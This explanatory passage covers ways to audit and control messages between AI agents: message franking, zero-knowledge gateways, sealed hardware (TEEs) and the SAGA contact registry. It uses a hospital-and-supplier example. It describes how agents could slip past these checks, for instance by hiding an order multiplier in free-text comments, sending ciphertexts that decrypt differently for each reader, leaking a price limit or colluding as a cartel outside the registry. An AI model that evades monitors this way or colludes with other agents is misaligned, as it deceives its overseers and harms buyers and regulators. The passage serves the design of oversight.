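Sometimes the recipient of a message wants to show it to an overseer. Facebook faced this problem in 2016, when it added end-to-end encryption to some Messenger chats. It wanted users to be able to report abusive messages, but it couldn't read the messages to check that a report was genuine. Its solution, message franking, could work for a broker between agents:

1. The supplier's software makes a commitment to its message and encrypts the message together with the random number that opens the commitment.
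2. The broker receives the ciphertext and the commitment. It stamps the commitment, along with the sender, recipient and time, using a secret key of its own.
3. The hospital's software decrypts the message and refuses it if the commitment doesn't match.
4. If there is a dispute, the hospital gives the broker the message, the random number and the stamp. The broker checks all three and confirms what the supplier sent.

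The broker learns the contents of only the reported message. The method takes little computation, just a few hashes per message. But only the broker can check the stamp, so an auditor has to trust the broker, and a dishonest broker could help the hospital frame the supplier.

Anyone could check a message with a digital signature, so signatures are better evidence for the hospital, which may need to convince a court that the supplier promised a price of 84 euros. Franking may suit Alice's calendar agent better. Alice could report a harassing message to the company that carried it, but somebody who stole her messages could not prove to the public who wrote them.

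The commitment has to match exactly one message. In 2018, Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues showed that Facebook's method for attachments did not ensure this. They could construct a file that showed the recipient an abusive picture but looked harmless to Facebook when reported. A supplier's agent could do the same with a contract unless the software used a stricter commitment.

Franking also depends on a recipient being willing to report a message. The hospital would report a broken promise, but five suppliers whose agents had agreed on a minimum price would have no reason to report one another.

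### A gateway that accepts proofs

A hospital's gateway can block outgoing orders for more than 100 units, but an ordinary gateway has to decrypt each order first. Grubbs, Arun and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (2022). The agent's software sends the gateway the ciphertext with a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden message complies with the rule. The gateway forwards the message if the proof is valid and blocks it otherwise. The supplier's server receives ordinary TLS traffic and doesn't have to process the proof.

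The proof has to cover the key as well as the message. With the encryption that TLS commonly uses, a dishonest sender can prepare a ciphertext that decrypts to different messages under different keys, as with the picture that fooled Facebook. An agent could then prove that the ciphertext held an order for 50 while the supplier decrypted an order for 500. Grubbs, Arun and colleagues prevent this by also making the sender prove that its key came from the start of that connection, which the gateway saw.

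Researchers tried the method on web address lookups, so that a network could enforce a list of blocked sites without learning which sites people visited. In the favourable cases, making a proof took several seconds and checking it took 2 to 5 milliseconds. The sender might also have to store hundreds of megabytes of data for making proofs. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for an order of oximeters, but the delays would add up over twenty rounds of bargaining.

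The rule has to be precise enough for a mathematical proof. "The quantity field is at most 100" qualifies, but "the message gives no hint of our price limit" doesn't. An agent could also get around a precise rule by writing "50" in the quantity field and "please send ten times this amount" in the comments. The hospital would have to ban free text or accept that the proof covered only part of the message.

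### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids this difficulty because it works with plaintext, inside a sealed part of a processor. The hospital and the supplier could use one to settle whether the order was for 50 or 500:

1. The two companies and the auditor agree on a checking program and note its digital fingerprint.
2. The sealed machine loads the program. The processor signs a statement of the program's fingerprint, using a key from the chip's manufacturer.
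3. Each company's software checks the statement, then encrypts its messages with a key that only the program can use.
4. The program reads the messages, gives the auditor the quantity and deletes the text.

The checking program can be a language model, so it could also look for hints at the price limit, however they are worded. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, still requires too much computation for this. According to *AI Assistants*, it is as confidential as end-to-end encryption but far from practical for AI models.

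The best-known uses so far are in messaging apps, which have begun to offer AI features such as summaries. In September 2026, EFF published a critique by Portnoy and Klosowski, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. They question whether TEEs solve the problem for features that need a company's server, and worry less about AI that runs entirely on a phone.

The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, lists three guarantees that such a server must provide at once. Data must not leave the machine, the machine must run exactly the software the user expects, and the user must be able to verify this remotely. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an ACLU article by dkg, argues that these guarantees rest on shaky foundations, especially when the adversary is as powerful as Meta, which owns WhatsApp.

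An audit of WhatsApp's own system supports some of this concern. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that broke the system's privacy protection. The auditors found them before launch, and Meta fixed them all. The auditors warn that anything the machine reads but leaves out of its fingerprint can become a weakness. For instance, if the hospital's checking program took its settings from a separate file, the machine's owner might change the settings without changing the fingerprint.

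The owner can also attack the hardware directly. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record traffic between a processor and its memory, and extracted the keys that processors use to sign their statements. An attacker with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* finds the case for using TEEs to monitor AI development compelling, but considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem.

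Defenders of TEEs can answer that the realistic alternative is often worse. Schneier points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that cloud servers ordinarily have to work on unencrypted data, and that TEEs separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. Barczentewicz argues in *Trustworthy privacy for AI* that Apple could open the AI in its sealed servers to app developers without much more risk than users already accept when they give apps access to their data.

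This reply is stronger for agents than for people. When two people use an encrypted app, nobody else needs the plaintext, so sending it to a sealed server adds a risk. An agent on a rented model already sends its messages to the model provider in plaintext. Moving that model into a TEE would reduce the number of people who can read those messages, even if a determined attacker could still get in.

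The location of the sealed machine matters a lot in an audit. The supplier would be unwise to send its messages to a machine in the hospital's basement, and the hospital should be equally wary of one at the supplier's office. A third company's locked data centre would be safer, although both sides would then have to trust that company and the chip's manufacturer.

### Deciding which agents may talk

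An operator can also prevent some problems by limiting who its agent can talk to. SAGA, the design by Syros and colleagues in which agents find one another through a central registry, enforces such limits without inspecting messages.

Each user gives the registry a contact policy and a supply of one-time keys. Suppose a sales representative at a hospital's supplier wants their agent to contact the hospital's purchasing agent. The supplier's agent asks the registry, which checks the hospital's policy and provides one of the hospital's keys. The two agents use that key to agree on a shared secret, and the hospital's agent issues a token that expires after a set time or number of requests. The supplier's agent attaches the token to every message. When the token expires, the supplier's agent has to request another key from the registry.

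The policy also limits how many keys each caller can get. In an example from Syros and colleagues, Alice's calendar agent may have 15 keys, while other calendar agents at the same company may have 10 each. If every token allowed 20 requests, Alice's agent could make at most

15 × 20 = 300

requests before the other user had to allow more. Longer-lived tokens mean fewer trips to the registry, but they give a hacked agent more time to do damage. In tests with agents that scheduled meetings, filed expenses and wrote documents together, the extra steps added little delay and didn't affect the results.

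A user can block a caller or deactivate their own agent at any time, but can't deactivate anyone else's. All of this relies on the registry to apply the policies honestly and to verify that there is a real person behind each agent.

A supplier that wanted to comply with competition law could forbid its sales agent to accept contact from rival suppliers' agents. The registry also counts the keys it has issued to each pair of agents, so a competition authority could learn from it that two rivals' agents had been in touch, but not whether they had discussed prices or a shared delivery van. Suppliers that wanted to hide a cartel could connect their agents without using the registry.

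### Questions nobody thought to ask

The hospital might have proved every week that its agent paid no more than 90 euros for an oximeter. The proof would have been valid when the agent bargained well. It would have been just as valid when the agent told the supplier its limit, or when five suppliers' agents had agreed never to sell for less than 90. Somebody has to choose the question before any of these methods can answer it, and each answer leaves out something that the hospital might care about:

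| Question | What could answer it | What the answer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Was the price within the limit? | A zero-knowledge proof | Whether the agent could have paid less |
| Was the order for 100 units or fewer? | A gateway that accepts proofs | Whether the wards needed that many |
| Did the agent reveal its limit? | A language model in a TEE | A hint that the model doesn't recognise |
| Were two suppliers' agents in contact? | SAGA's registry | Contact outside the registry, and what they discussed |
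| Why did 500 oximeters arrive? | Usually a person reading the messages | Anything the agents didn't write down |

To answer the last question, the hospital would need an audit copy or something like it. An investigator might start by checking the quantity, notice an odd remark about boxes of ten, and only then think to ask how the supplier's agent counted units. The outside investigators in the Hugging Face incident had a similarly open-ended task.

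Routine checks can still reduce how much anybody has to read. If the agents had cryptographically committed to each message when they sent it, the hospital could open a single message in a later dispute and prove that the hospital hadn't altered the text, while keeping the others sealed. An auditor would need to read only the negotiations that failed a check, plus a random sample of those that passed, in case the checks tested for the wrong thing.

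A TEE is more flexible than a mathematical proof, because a language model inside it could answer new questions about stored messages. But an auditor who could ask anything could ask for the price limit, or for the whole conversation one sentence at a time. The companies that own the messages would therefore want to approve each question. That could work between a hospital and a supplier, but a competition authority that suspected both owners of running a cartel couldn't ask for their approval without warning them.
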